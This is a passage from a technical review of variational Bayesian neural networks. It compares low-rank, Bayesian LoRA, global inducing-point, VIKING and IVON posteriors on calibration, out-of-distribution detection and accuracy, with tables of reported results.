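| Low-rank factors | 0.433 | 0.802 | 0.114 | 0.710 | 0.527 | 0.640 |
| Rank-1 multipliers | 0.317 | 0.705 | 0.307 | 0.580 | 0.507 | 0.613 |
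| SWAG | 0.359 | 0.634 | 0.216 | 0.585 | 0.556 | 0.613 |

On the hospital data, the low-rank posterior was the best at recognising newborns but had the worst NLL in the table. Its AUROC was 0.802 ± 0.018 (standard deviation across runs), compared with 0.770 ± 0.051 for the mean-field posterior and 0.738 ± 0.061 for the ensemble. This lead is uncertain, and Toure and Stephens acknowledge that some of their error bars overlap. When they instead initialised the same low-rank posterior from the singular value decomposition of an ordinary trained network, its AUROC was only 0.713, a drop larger than its original lead over the mean-field posterior.

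The NLL on this dataset is hard to interpret because training weighted each death 11.88 times as heavily as each survival. This weighting raises predicted risks, so a network that fits the weighted loss well will be poorly calibrated.

The low-rank posterior has its clearest advantage over the mean-field posterior in the air-quality experiment, where the mean-field posterior could not distinguish Guangzhou from Beijing at all. The difference of 0.218 in AUROC is several times the variation between runs. The two posteriors were nearly equal in calibration and in their ability to flag difficult cases. Excluding the 20% of predictions with the highest variance left a mean absolute error of 8.71 for the low-rank network, 8.82 for the mean-field network and 9.21 for the ensemble, although the ensemble had the lowest error on the full test set.

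The rank restriction was mild for the matrix that receives the 15 input features. That matrix is 15 by 256, so its rank is at most 15, and the experiment used rank 14. The factorised form needs 7,588 parameters for it, compared with 7,680 for the mean-field form. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the different prior and noise structure that the factors create, and less from the low rank.

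The nominal 95% intervals for air quality contained the true value 79% of the time for both the low-rank and the mean-field network, 45% for rank-1 multipliers and 31% for the ensemble. SWAG was much closer to the target, at 97%. Toure and Stephens discount this result because SWAG's intervals were 87 units wide on average, while its typical error was about 10.5. But the low-rank intervals were also poorly calibrated, since they missed the true value 21% of the time, about four times the intended rate.

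On film reviews, the differences in OOD detection were again within the spread between runs. The low-rank transformer's main benefit was its smaller size. It had 1.5 million parameters, compared with 9.9 million for the ordinary network, 19.8 million for the mean-field one and 49.6 million for the ensemble. It trained in 8.2 minutes, compared with 23.1 for the mean-field network. SWAG reached almost the same accuracy but stored 208 million numbers. In the small hospital network, the low-rank method was no faster, because sampling and multiplying two matrices took slightly longer than handling one.

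Toure and Stephens also averaged five low-rank transformers, in a single run of the experiment. The average had an NLL of 0.415, an ECE of 0.054 and an OOD AUROC of 0.731, all better than the ordinary ensemble. The five models together had fewer parameters than a single ordinary transformer. A single low-rank transformer had an ECE of 0.166, so most of the improvement came from averaging separately trained models.

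The tuning favours the low-rank posterior in this comparison. Toure and Stephens chose the rank from trial runs that plotted OOD AUROC against calibration, so the score on which the method looks best also guided that choice. They also tuned the KL weight $\beta$ and used the same value for the mean-field networks, whose KL term covers several times as many parameters. They set $\beta$ to $0.09/N$ for air quality and to 0.001 divided by the number of minibatches for film reviews. Both values are below the usual starting point they give, which is $1/N$ or one over the number of minibatches, depending on the implementation, so the low-rank and mean-field posteriors are both tempered. They found that a larger $\beta$ generally improves OOD detection and can harm accuracy, which makes it difficult to attribute a score to the shape of the posterior.

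The rank-1 baseline had a single set of random multipliers, whereas Dusenberry and colleagues obtained their strong results with a mixture of four components. Using four components would have added few parameters to the baseline.

In a further test on MNIST, with hidden layers of 1,200 units, the mean-field network had an accuracy of 98.2% and an ECE of 0.008. A rank-25 network had an accuracy of 97.3% and an ECE of 0.010, with about a twentieth of the parameters. The low-rank network showed less model uncertainty, with an average mutual information of 0.096 against 0.124. So low-rank factors do not always produce wider uncertainty than the mean-field posterior, although Toure and Stephens suggest wider uncertainty as an explanation for their OOD results.

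### Low-rank updates to language models

Low-rank factors are already standard in adapting large language models. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights $W_0$ and trains only an update,

$$W=W_0+AB^\top.$$

For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and $r=8$, the low-rank update has 65,536 parameters instead of 16.8 million. Fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to make the model overconfident, and having so few trainable parameters makes a Bayesian treatment computationally feasible. Low-rank fine-tuning also fits the theory better than training from scratch does, because the model already restricts the update to low rank.

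Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, make only one factor random. LoRA starts with $B=0$, so that the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Noise in $B$ would disturb that starting point and make early training unstable. They therefore treat $B$ as an ordinary parameter and give the entries of $A$ independent Gaussians. With $B$ fixed, the covariance between two weights that leave the same input is

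$$\sum_k\operatorname{Var}(A_{ik})\,B_{jk}B_{j'k},$$

and weights that leave different inputs are independent. As with independent dropout noise, these correlations do not change the variance of any single output of the layer.

The distribution over $W$ is singular here too. Wang and colleagues prove that its KL divergence from the prior equals the KL divergence over $A$ alone if the prior over $W$ has a matching low-rank covariance built from $BB^\top$. Such a prior changes whenever training changes $B$. It is simpler to treat only $A$ as random, with a fixed Gaussian prior, and $B$ as part of the model. The objective is then an ELBO with a reweighted KL term, but the posterior does not include uncertainty about $B$.

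The experiments used Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on six sets of common-sense reasoning questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) in per cent. Laplace-LoRA applies a Laplace approximation to a low-rank update that has already been trained.

| Method | Winogrande-S | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Winogrande-M | OpenBookQA | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
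| Ordinary LoRA | 29.8 | 29.0 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 |
| Ensemble of three LoRAs | 28.5 | 29.2 | 12.6 | 20.9 | 15.3 | 9.6 |
| Bayes by Backprop on $A$ | 21.8 | 26.2 | 12.3 | 15.8 | 11.4 | 3.7 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 4.2 | 16.3 | 33.3 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| BLoB, posterior mean only | 20.6 | 20.6 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 8.4 | 2.5 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 9.4 | 9.6 | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

BLoB cut the expected calibration error of ordinary LoRA by more than half on every dataset, with almost no change in accuracy. Bayes by Backprop achieved much less with the same family of posteriors, independent Gaussians on $A$ with $B$ fixed, so the difference must come from how Wang and colleagues trained BLoB. They write each standard deviation as the square of a parameter, which makes the KL term fall faster early in training. They also reweight that term and randomly flip the signs of the noise so that examples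 in a minibatch do not share it. Predicting with the posterior mean alone, without sampling, achieved 39% to 53% of the reduction in calibration error, depending on the dataset, so noise during training evidently leads to better point estimates.

The rest came from model uncertainty, which helped less consistently as the questions became less like the training data. After fine-tuning on elementary science questions from OpenBookQA, BLoB had an ECE of 9.8% on college chemistry, slightly better than Laplace-LoRA's 10.8%. On college physics, BLoB's ECE was 18.3% and Laplace-LoRA's was 13.9%.

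### Full or factorised covariance over the factors

Later methods change which parts of the update are random, and this affects the correlations between weights more than the choice between a full and a factorised covariance does. The table assumes all the random numbers are independent.

| Random part of $AB^\top$ | Which weights in the layer are correlated |
|---|---|
| $A$ only, as in BLoB | those with the same input |
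| $A$ and $B$ | those with the same input or the same output |
| One factor per rank component | potentially all |
| A small matrix $R$ placed between fixed $A$ and $B^\top$ | potentially all |

In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) apply random masks to the $r$ rank components, so each mask switches a rank-1 piece of the update on or off. If the factors $A$ and $B$ are fixed, the covariance of weights $(i,j)$ and $(i',j')$ is $\sum_k\operatorname{Var}(z_k)A_{ik}B_{jk}A_{i'k}B_{j'k}$, where $z_k$ is the mask on component $k$. Weights in different rows and columns can therefore be correlated, but each layer has only $r$ random numbers. They report excellent calibration without a loss of accuracy.

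*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) describes BayesLoRA, which also puts its uncertainty in the rank components. It was better calibrated than Bayes by Backprop, which had more than twice as many parameters. BayesLoRA was more accurate than BLoB on almost all tasks, but BLoB had lower ECE and NLL. Because BayesLoRA uses an improper prior, it needs to be checked for whether a true posterior exists, as Hron and colleagues did for variational dropout.

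A full covariance within each row of $A$ need not produce the correlations that matter either, which are those between weights that enter the same output. *Robust and Efficient Fine-tuning of LLMs with Bayesian Reparameterization of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2024) gives each input's row of $r$ numbers in $A$ a joint Gaussian, with a learned $r$ by $r$ covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all inputs. If $B$ is fixed, two weights with the same input have covariance $\sum_{k,l}B_{jk}\Sigma_{kl}B_{j'l}$. Weights with different inputs remain independent because the method draws each row separately, so correlating weights that enter the same output would require dependence between rows.

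*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (Dubovik, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of factorised and non-factorised covariances. Its method computes $A$ and $B$ from the pretrained weights, freezes them, and learns only an $r$ by $r$ matrix $R$ between them. An earlier version, in *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (2025), halved the ECE of LoRA with a tenth of its parameters. Both papers fit a Gaussian with SWAG instead of variational inference, and the 2026 paper also uses a Laplace approximation. Their results therefore show what modelling covariance can contribute, but not which covariance would result from optimising the ELBO.

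With SWAG, Dubovik and colleagues varied the rank $k$ of the covariance of $R$ in a RoBERTa-large text model on two language tasks. Calibration was best at low ranks, particularly $k=2$ or $k=5$, and became much worse only at $k=0$, which removes every off-diagonal entry. This suggests that some correlation helps and that a little is enough. But in their formula for the covariance,

$$\Sigma\approx\tfrac12\big(\hat D\hat D^\top+\operatorname{diag}(\hat\sigma^2)\big),$$

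the term $\hat D\hat D^\top$, built from the last $k$ deviations of $R$ from its running average, also adds to the variances. As the formula is written, removing it makes the posterior narrower as well as uncorrelated, so the lost calibration may be due to either change.

The Laplace experiments compare a diagonal covariance with a Kronecker-factored one. On RoBERTa-large, the Kronecker version generally had slightly better NLL and ECE. The choice of $A$ and $B$ mattered more than the covariance. Bases computed from the singular value decomposition of the pretrained weights clearly beat random ones on the two larger datasets with either covariance. On Llama2-7B, the ECE showed no clear pattern.

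These results suggest a small advantage for correlated factors, but it is not reliable across models. The experiments also do not compare dependent weights with independent ones, because even a diagonal covariance over $R$ correlates weights throughout the layer.

A model can also be better calibrated than another but less accurate. On ARC-Challenge, the smallest Laplace version that Dubovik and colleagues tested had a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA (6.0% against 7.4%), but it answered fewer questions correctly (53.6% against 65.3%).

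*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) derives its weight update from a sparse Gaussian process. The update has a small random matrix between two outer ones, and a normalizing flow makes the posterior more flexible. The method improved NLL in tests that included a 30-billion-parameter model. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) treats the adapters as ordinary parameters and restricts the variational posterior to the last layer. It can therefore draw many samples with one pass through the language model, whereas BLoB needs a full pass for each. The paper reports better accuracy and calibration than earlier methods on six benchmarks, which suggests that good scores do not require a distribution over the low-rank factors.

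Dubovik and colleagues also separated model uncertainty from total predictive entropy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large to judge whether sentences are grammatical and tested whether its uncertainty could identify sentences from two other datasets. With a SWAG posterior over $R$, total entropy gave AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.74. The same adapter without a posterior gave 0.70 and 0.84. Model uncertainty alone, the part the posterior adds, gave only 0.58 and 0.64.

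## Correlating all the weights of a network

Most structured posteriors, including the factor posteriors of *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, make the layers independent of one another. A network's output, however, depends on products of weights from different layers. The simplest example has one hidden unit:

$$f(x)=b\,\max(0,\,a x).$$

Doubling $a$ and halving $b$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can determine the product $ab$ but not the individual weights. If $a$ and $b$ are independent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, the output at $x=1$ has a standard deviation of about 0.43. A posterior in which $b$ falls as $a$ rises could keep each weight's standard deviation at 0.3 with almost no uncertainty in the output.

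Large networks have many such trade-offs because they usually have far more weights than training examples. This over-parametrisation is the main argument for correlating all the weights. The full covariance matrix is too large to store, so methods that correlate all the weights compute the correlations from the data instead.

### Passing pseudo-inputs through the network

Ober and Aitchison (2020), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*, begin with the last layer. If all the earlier weights are fixed, the last hidden layer supplies fixed features and the output weights face an ordinary linear regression. The ELBO depends on the posterior over these output weights only through

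$$-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(W_{\text{last}}\mid W_{\text{earlier}})\,\|\,p(W_{\text{last}}\mid D,W_{\text{earlier}})\big),$$

so the best choice is the exact regression posterior, which has a formula when the noise is Gaussian. The features depend on the earlier weights, so this posterior links the last layer to all the others.

The same approach cannot be used in every layer, because passing the whole training set through the network at each step takes too much computation and hidden layers have no target outputs to regress on. Ober and Aitchison therefore learn a small set of $M$ artificial inputs $Z_0$ and, for each layer $\ell$, a matrix of pseudo-outputs $\tilde Y_\ell$ with a precision matrix $P_\ell$. If the previous layer has $n$ units and each weight has prior variance $1/n$, layer $\ell$ works as follows.

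1. Compute the covariance and mean of the weights,
$$\Sigma_\ell=\big(nI+\phi(Z_{\ell-1})^\top P_\ell\,\phi(Z_{\ell-1})\big)^{-1},\qquad M_\ell=\Sigma_\ell\,\phi(Z_{\ell-1})^\top P_\ell\,\tilde Y_\ell,$$
where $\phi$ is the activation function, which the first layer omits.
2. Draw $W_\ell$, whose columns are independent Gaussians with means from $M_\ell$ and covariance $\Sigma_\ell$.
3. Add $\log p(W_\ell)-\log q(W_\ell\mid W_1,\dots,W_{\ell-1})$ to the ELBO.
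4. Multiply both the pseudo-inputs and the real minibatch by the sampled weights, which gives $Z_\ell=\phi(Z_{\ell-1})W_\ell$ and the minibatch's activations for the next layer.

After the last layer, the log-likelihood of the minibatch completes the ELBO. Gradient descent then adjusts $Z_0$, $\tilde Y_\ell$ and $P_\ell$.

Within a layer, the pseudo-inputs add a term of rank at most $M$ to the prior precision, which is SLANG's form.

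A linear network $f(x)=b\,a\,x$ shows how the layers become dependent. Suppose both weights have a standard Gaussian prior, the first layer keeps that prior, and the second has one pseudo-input at $x=1$ with pseudo-output 1 and precision 20. Given $a$, the weight $b$ has variance $1/(1+20a^2)$ and mean $20a/(1+20a^2)$.

| Sampled $a$ | Mean of $b$ | Standard deviation of $b$ | Mean output at $x=1$ |
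|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| −1 | −0.95 | 0.22 | 0.95 |

The second weight compensates for any change in the first, including a change of sign. Each layer is Gaussian given the layers before it, but the joint distribution is not Gaussian. Here it has a peak for each sign of $a$, whereas a Gaussian has only one peak, even with an unrestricted covariance matrix.

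Louizos and Welling had also conditioned weights on pseudo-data, but with separate pseudo-inputs for each layer, so their layers remained independent. *Sparse Uncertainty Representation in Deep Learning with Inducing Weights* (Ritter, Kukla and colleagues, 2021) also keeps layers independent, attaching a small matrix of "inducing weights" to each one to save memory. The resulting networks needed at most 24.3% of the parameters of one ordinary network. On a regression with two clusters of points, the version with independent inducing weights underestimated uncertainty overall compared with the No-U-Turn Sampler.

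### How much closer to the true posterior

Ober and Aitchison used a toy problem with 40 points from a cubic curve, with a gap in the middle, and fitted a network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. By eye, the global method's error bars were the closest to those of HMC and widened in the gap. The factorised posterior and one with separate pseudo-inputs for each layer fitted the data but gave unreasonable error bars.

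The first layer's outputs also varied less with the factorised posterior, with an average variance of 0.07 compared with 0.48 for global pseudo-inputs. Layers that are independent in the posterior have to be nearly deterministic to fit the data, because noise in one layer cannot cancel noise in another.

For images, they trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation or tempering, using 500 pseudo-inputs and a prior that lets neighbouring weights in a filter correlate.

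| Posterior | ELBO per image | NLL | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | −1.06 | 0.58 | 80.3% | 0.045 |
| Separate pseudo-inputs per layer | −0.84 | 0.62 | 79.0% | 0.018 |
| Factorised, global last layer | −0.91 | 0.49 | 83.3% | 0.036 |
| Global pseudo-inputs | −0.68 | 0.40 | 86.7% | 0.021 |

The ELBO column is unusually good evidence of how close each posterior is to the true one, because all four approximate the same model. With 50,000 training images, the global posterior is about 19,000 nats closer to the true posterior in KL divergence than the factorised one. Interchangeable units explain little of this gap, since 32 channels can account for at most 82 nats per layer.

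A posterior that is closer in this sense doesn't always predict better. Separate pseudo-inputs gave a better ELBO and a much better ECE than the factorised posterior, but a worse NLL and lower accuracy. The global method had the best ELBO on almost all the small regression datasets but not always the best test log-likelihood, which Ober and Aitchison attribute to misspecified models.

They also compared entropy on CIFAR-10 test images with entropy on unfamiliar images of house numbers. The average on CIFAR-10 was 0.34 times that on house numbers with global pseudo-inputs and 0.46 times with the factorised posterior, so the global method separated the two datasets better.

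The method scales poorly with layer width. For a layer with $n$ inputs and outputs and a minibatch of $P$ examples, computation grows as $n^3+Mn^2+Pn^2$. A convolutional layer with 512 input channels and 3 by 3 filters requires inverting a 4,608 by 4,608 matrix. In a timing test on MNIST, each pass over the data took 65 seconds, compared with 19 for the factorised posterior. Ober and Aitchison could not scale the full method to ResNet-18. On that network they applied it only to the last layer, with data augmentation and the KL term reduced by a factor of 20, and accuracy rose from 87.5% to 92.4%.

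### Choosing models with the ELBO

A lower bound close to $\log p(D)$ would let researchers choose priors and architectures without held-out data. Ober calls this the distinctive promise of variational inference, but notes that approximate posteriors have usually been too inflexible to give such a tight bound.

Deep linear networks show the problem with independent layers. Ober and Aitchison generated 1,000 training points from a linear model with five inputs and fitted linear networks of increasing depth and width. The ELBO of posteriors with independent layers fell rapidly with depth and width. Selecting an architecture by ELBO would therefore favor small networks because of the approximation, not the data. With global pseudo-inputs, the ELBO fell much more slowly with depth, and wider networks did better.

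A version that drew the weights of all earlier layers from the prior and conditioned only the last layer's also did well. This posterior has no KL penalty in the earlier layers, whereas Coker and colleagues' wide factorised networks return to the prior because they have to move weights in several layers at once. If the pseudo-inputs and pseudo-outputs are the training data, then as the network widens, this posterior's predictions approach the same Gaussian process as the true posterior's.

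Learning the prior is another form of model selection. Ober and Aitchison trained networks on 500 MNIST digits. A network that ignores the data and gives each class a probability of 0.1 has an ELBO of about −2.30 per image. When the prior could shrink, only the global posterior gave an ELBO above this baseline. The best ELBOs for the other posteriors were about equal to it.

On CIFAR-10 they compared the prior with correlated filters to one that learns only a scale. With global pseudo-inputs, the correlated prior raised the ELBO from −0.75 to −0.68 and lowered the NLL from 0.43 to 0.40, so the ELBO was higher for the better model. The same was true for two of the other three posteriors. For the third, which uses separate pseudo-inputs per layer, the ELBO improved but the NLL worsened from 0.60 to 0.62. These comparisons are encouraging but few, and Ober acknowledges that the thesis does not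 directly investigate model selection.

### Directions that leave the loss unchanged

Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, use over-parametrisation directly. Let $m$ be the mean of the weights, and let $J$ be a matrix with one row per training example, holding the gradient of that example's log-likelihood at $m$. With $N$ examples and $K$ weights, $J$ is $N$ by $K$. A small step $v$ with $Jv=0$ leaves the loss on every training example unchanged to first order. These directions form the kernel of $J$, and the directions perpendicular to them form what Fadel and colleagues call the image. VIKING gives each subspace a single variance:

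$$\Sigma=\sigma_{\ker}^2\,Q+\sigma_{\mathrm{im}}^2\,(I-Q),$$

where the matrix $Q$ projects any vector onto the kernel. The image variance controls uncertainty on the training data, and the kernel variance controls uncertainty elsewhere. Because $J$ covers the whole network, $Q$ generally correlates weights in all layers.

In the network with one hidden unit, at $a=b=1$, the gradient for any positive input points along $(1,1)$, so the kernel is the direction $(1,-1)$, in which one weight rises and the other falls. Moving in this direction keeps the product $ab$ nearly constant only for small steps. Changing both weights by 0.1 takes the product from 1 to 0.99, but changing them by 1 takes it to zero. VIKING follows this direction, which is tangent to the curve $ab=1$, while global pseudo-inputs follow the curve itself.

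A ResNet with 272,378 weights trained on 50,000 images has at least 222,378 kernel directions. The smaller LeNet that Fadel and colleagues trained on MNIST has 44,426 weights for 60,000 images, so its kernel may not contain any.

In the linear regression with 1,024 weights and all the data along one direction, this covariance matches the true posterior exactly. It no longer matches when the data constrain some directions much more than others. Suppose the prior precision is 1 and the data add a precision of 20 in one direction and 2,000 in another. The best single image variance is $2/(21+2001)\approx0.001$, which is 48 times smaller than the true variance in the first direction and twice as large in the second.

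Using gradients of the loss also causes a problem in regression. An example that the network fits perfectly has a gradient of zero, so its direction is included in the kernel even though moving the weights along it would change the prediction.

### The KL term in closed form

Since $Q$ is a projection, $\Sigma$ has only two distinct eigenvalues. If the kernel has $R$ dimensions and the prior is $\mathcal N(0,\alpha^{-1}I)$,

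$$\operatorname{tr}\Sigma=R\,\sigma_{\ker}^2+(K-R)\,\sigma_{\mathrm{im}}^2,\qquad \log\det\Sigma=2R\log\sigma_{\ker}+2(K-R)\log\sigma_{\mathrm{im}},$$

and the KL divergence is

$$\tfrac12\big(\alpha\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-K+\alpha\|m\|^2-K\log\alpha-\log\det\Sigma\big).$$

Fadel and colleagues show that the KL term alone is smallest when the kernel variance equals the prior variance, so they set $\alpha=1/\sigma_{\ker}^2$ throughout training. Substituting this and writing $\rho=\sigma_{\mathrm{im}}^2/\sigma_{\ker}^2$ leaves

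$$\tfrac12\Big(\alpha\|m\|^2+(K-R)(\rho-1-\log\rho)\Big).$$

Kernel directions contribute nothing because the posterior equals the prior along them, as it does in linear regression for directions without data. The drawback is that the prior now changes whenever training changes $\sigma_{\ker}$.

The only unknown is $R$, the dimension of the kernel. For a vector $\epsilon$ of standard Gaussian numbers, the average of $\epsilon^\top Q\epsilon$ is the trace of $Q$, which equals $R$, so we can estimate $R$ from the samples already drawn for training.

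### Projecting without the matrix

For the ResNet with 272,378 weights, $Q$ would take about 300 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. VIKING never forms it. To sample, it draws a standard Gaussian vector $\epsilon$ and finds the nearest vector in the kernel,

$$\epsilon_{\ker}=\epsilon-J^\top\lambda,\qquad (JJ^\top)\lambda=J\epsilon.$$

The remainder is $\epsilon_{\mathrm{im}}=\epsilon-\epsilon_{\ker}$, and the sampled weights are $m+\sigma_{\ker}\epsilon_{\ker}+\sigma_{\mathrm{im}}\epsilon_{\mathrm{im}}$. For two weights with $J=(1,1)$ and $\epsilon=(1.2,-0.4)$, the equation becomes $2\lambda=0.8$, so $\lambda=0.4$. The kernel part is then $(0.8,-0.8)$ and the image part is $(0.4,0.4)$.

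Conjugate gradients is an iterative method that solves for $\lambda$ using only products of $J$ and $J^\top$ with vectors, which automatic differentiation can compute. Rounding errors can stop the two parts from being perpendicular, so Fadel and colleagues re-orthogonalise the search directions at each of ten iterations.

The full dataset is still too large for every training step. Miani and colleagues had shown that repeatedly projecting onto the kernel of one minibatch after another converges to the kernel for the whole dataset, but this takes at least one pass through the data, and the kernel moves whenever $m$ does. VIKING instead keeps a running sample and refreshes it at each step:

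$$\epsilon^{(t)}=Q^{(t)}\Big(\sqrt\gamma\,\epsilon^{(t-1)}+\sqrt{1-\gamma}\,\eta^{(t)}\Big),$$

where $Q^{(t)}$ projects onto the current minibatch's kernel and $\eta^{(t)}$ is fresh Gaussian noise. With $\gamma=1$ there is no fresh noise, and a small network on FashionMNIST reached the highest training accuracy but generalised worse. With $\gamma=0$ the sample depends only on the current minibatch.

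With intermediate values of $\gamma$, the constraint from each minibatch fades quickly. If only one minibatch constrains a direction, the variance in that direction is zero just after that minibatch and returns to $1-\gamma^s$ of its full value $s$ steps later. With $\gamma=0.5$, the value used on CIFAR-10, 94% of the variance is back after four steps, while one pass through the data takes more than 1,500 steps. The loss on recent minibatches therefore constrains the samples used in training, but the loss on older ones does so only to the extent that their gradients share directions with those of recent minibatches.

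The published pseudocode also computes the image part as the difference between the kernel vector at the start of the epoch and the current one. Samples drawn this way do not have covariance $\Sigma$, so the expected log-likelihood and the KL term would be computed for slightly different posteriors.

Fadel and colleagues count one backward pass per conjugate-gradient iteration. Their pseudocode projects twice per minibatch, once at the start of each epoch and once during training, so ten iterations per projection require about 21 backward passes, compared with one for ordinary training. To save time, they first train by maximum likelihood, typically for 20 or 50 epochs. If this warm-up is too long, the ELBO can get stuck, perhaps because the weights have settled in a sharp minimum where any noise is harmful.

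### IVON, a scalable mean-field optimiser

The strongest case against structured posteriors at large scale comes from a method with a factorised posterior, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON). Shen, Daheim and colleagues introduced it in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024) to challenge the view that variational training does not work for large networks. Each step updates a mean $m$ and a curvature estimate $h$ for every weight.

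1. Draw weights $\theta$ from the current posterior and compute the minibatch gradient $\hat g$ there.
2. Estimate the curvature as $\hat h=\hat g\,(\theta-m)/\sigma^2$.
3. Update running averages of $\hat g$ and $\hat h$.
4. Move the mean against the averaged gradient plus weight decay $\delta m$, divided by $h+\delta$.
5. Set $\sigma^2=1/\big(N(h+\delta)\big)$.

Step 2 estimates the curvature without computing second derivatives. For a loss with constant curvature, the gradient changes in proportion to the perturbation $\theta-m$, so averaging the product of the two recovers the curvature. The perturbations of different weights are independent, so the cross terms average to zero and only the diagonal remains. In linear regression, the variance in step 5 therefore converges to the mean-field optimum, $1/\Lambda_{ii}$.

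A single estimate $\hat h$ can be negative, which could make the variance negative. To prevent this, IVON adds $\tfrac12\rho^2(h-\hat h)^2/(h+\delta)$ to the running average $h$, whose update rate is $\rho$. Each update then multiplies $h+\delta$ by $1-z+\tfrac12z^2$, where $z=\rho(h-\hat h)/(h+\delta)$. This factor is at least $\tfrac12$, so $h+\delta$ stays positive.

*Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) compares these updates line by line with Adam's. The main differences are that Adam computes its gradient at the mean weights and divides by the square root of the averaged squared gradient.

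Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 language models from scratch on about 49 billion tokens. The largest, with 773 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, the usual optimiser. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so the difference is about 0.03 nats per token. They describe the compute required as nearly identical, but training the 355-million-parameter model took 44.7 hours with IVON and 37.5 with AdamW.

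For images, they compared predictions from the mean weights alone with the average over 64 samples.

| Method | ImageNet, ResNet-50: accuracy | NLL | ECE | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18: accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 0.066 | 64.1% | 3.357 | 0.278 |
| SGD with momentum | 76.6% | 0.917 | 0.038 | 74.5% | 1.083 | 0.113 |
| IVON, mean weights | 77.3% | 0.884 | 0.035 | 74.5% | 1.284 | 0.152 |
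| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 0.022 | 75.1% | 0.912 | 0.021 |

On ImageNet, about two thirds of the improvement in NLL over SGD came from better mean weights. On CIFAR-100, the mean weights had a worse NLL than SGD, but sampling more than made up for it. A factorised posterior can be useful at this scale, and most of the older mean-field results were poor partly because of how people trained the networks. IVON and Bayes by Backprop both fit independent Gaussians, but on CIFAR-10, with a network of about 272,000 weights, IVON had an NLL of 0.219 and Bayes by Backprop had 0.289.

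Shen and colleagues also averaged the predictions of five separately trained IVON models, which makes the posterior a mixture of Gaussians. Like Dusenberry and colleagues' mixture, it makes weights in all layers dependent. Its NLL was 0.179, better than the 0.198 of a deep ensemble of five, though its ECE rose from 0.008 to 0.029. Shen and colleagues left other flexible posteriors to future work.

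Later papers mostly changed what IVON optimises while keeping its diagonal Gaussian. *SVRG and Beyond via Posterior Correction* (2025) adds a correction that reduces gradient noise. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) adapts IVON to differentially private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any single training example. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses the weight noise for exploration in reinforcement learning, and *Train for Many, Update with One* (2026) applies it to reasoning with several samples per problem. Correlations between weights do arise when IVON trains low-rank adapters. *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) cites work of this kind and puts the extra computation at about 1%.

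### VIKING against IVON

Fadel and colleagues compared VIKING with IVON on five image datasets. They used a LeNet for the two MNIST variants, the small ResNet for SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The point estimate is an ordinary trained network.

| Dataset | Point estimate: accuracy | NLL | VIKING: accuracy | NLL | IVON: accuracy | NLL |
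|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 0.070 | 99.1% | 0.055 | 98.9% | 0.043 |
| FashionMNIST | 88.3% | 0.410 | 90.0% | 0.332 | 89.7% | 0.335 |
| SVHN | 94.7% | 0.201 | 96.0% | 0.177 | 94.3% | 0.302 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 0.536 | 87.7% | 0.407 | 83.5% | 0.817 |
| Imagenette | 85.2% | 0.481 | 88.7% | 0.403 | 87.6% | 0.656 |

VIKING's advantage is largest where networks have many more weights than examples, as Fadel and colleagues' argument predicts, but correlations may not be the cause. A last-layer Laplace approximation, which keeps a single set of weights for all the earlier layers, reached 89.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than VIKING's, with an NLL of 0.406.

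IVON's NLL was worse than the point estimate's on the three harder datasets, whereas Shen and colleagues found that IVON improved on ordinary training in every image experiment. Fadel and colleagues tuned IVON less than VIKING, searching 12 combinations of settings for IVON and 72 for VIKING. For IVON they tried learning rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$, while Shen and colleagues used 0.2 on a CIFAR-10 network of the same size. The best IVON settings had the largest learning rate, the smallest batch and the longest training in the grid on all four datasets the search covered, so better settings probably lie outside the grid.

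Shen and colleagues' NLL of 0.219 still can't be fairly compared with VIKING's 0.407. Their SGD baseline reached 91.9% accuracy with a network of that size, while the point estimate in Fadel and colleagues' experiments reached 82.4%, so the training procedures in the two sets of experiments differed for every method.

IVON is also sensitive to its settings. Shen and colleagues found that starting $h$ at 0.001 instead of 0.5 reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 92.7% to chance. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random starts of an 83-weight network, even after an exhaustive search for good settings. Tuning cannot fully explain VIKING's advantage over IVON, however, because VIKING still had a much better NLL on Imagenette, where Fadel and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 for IVON.

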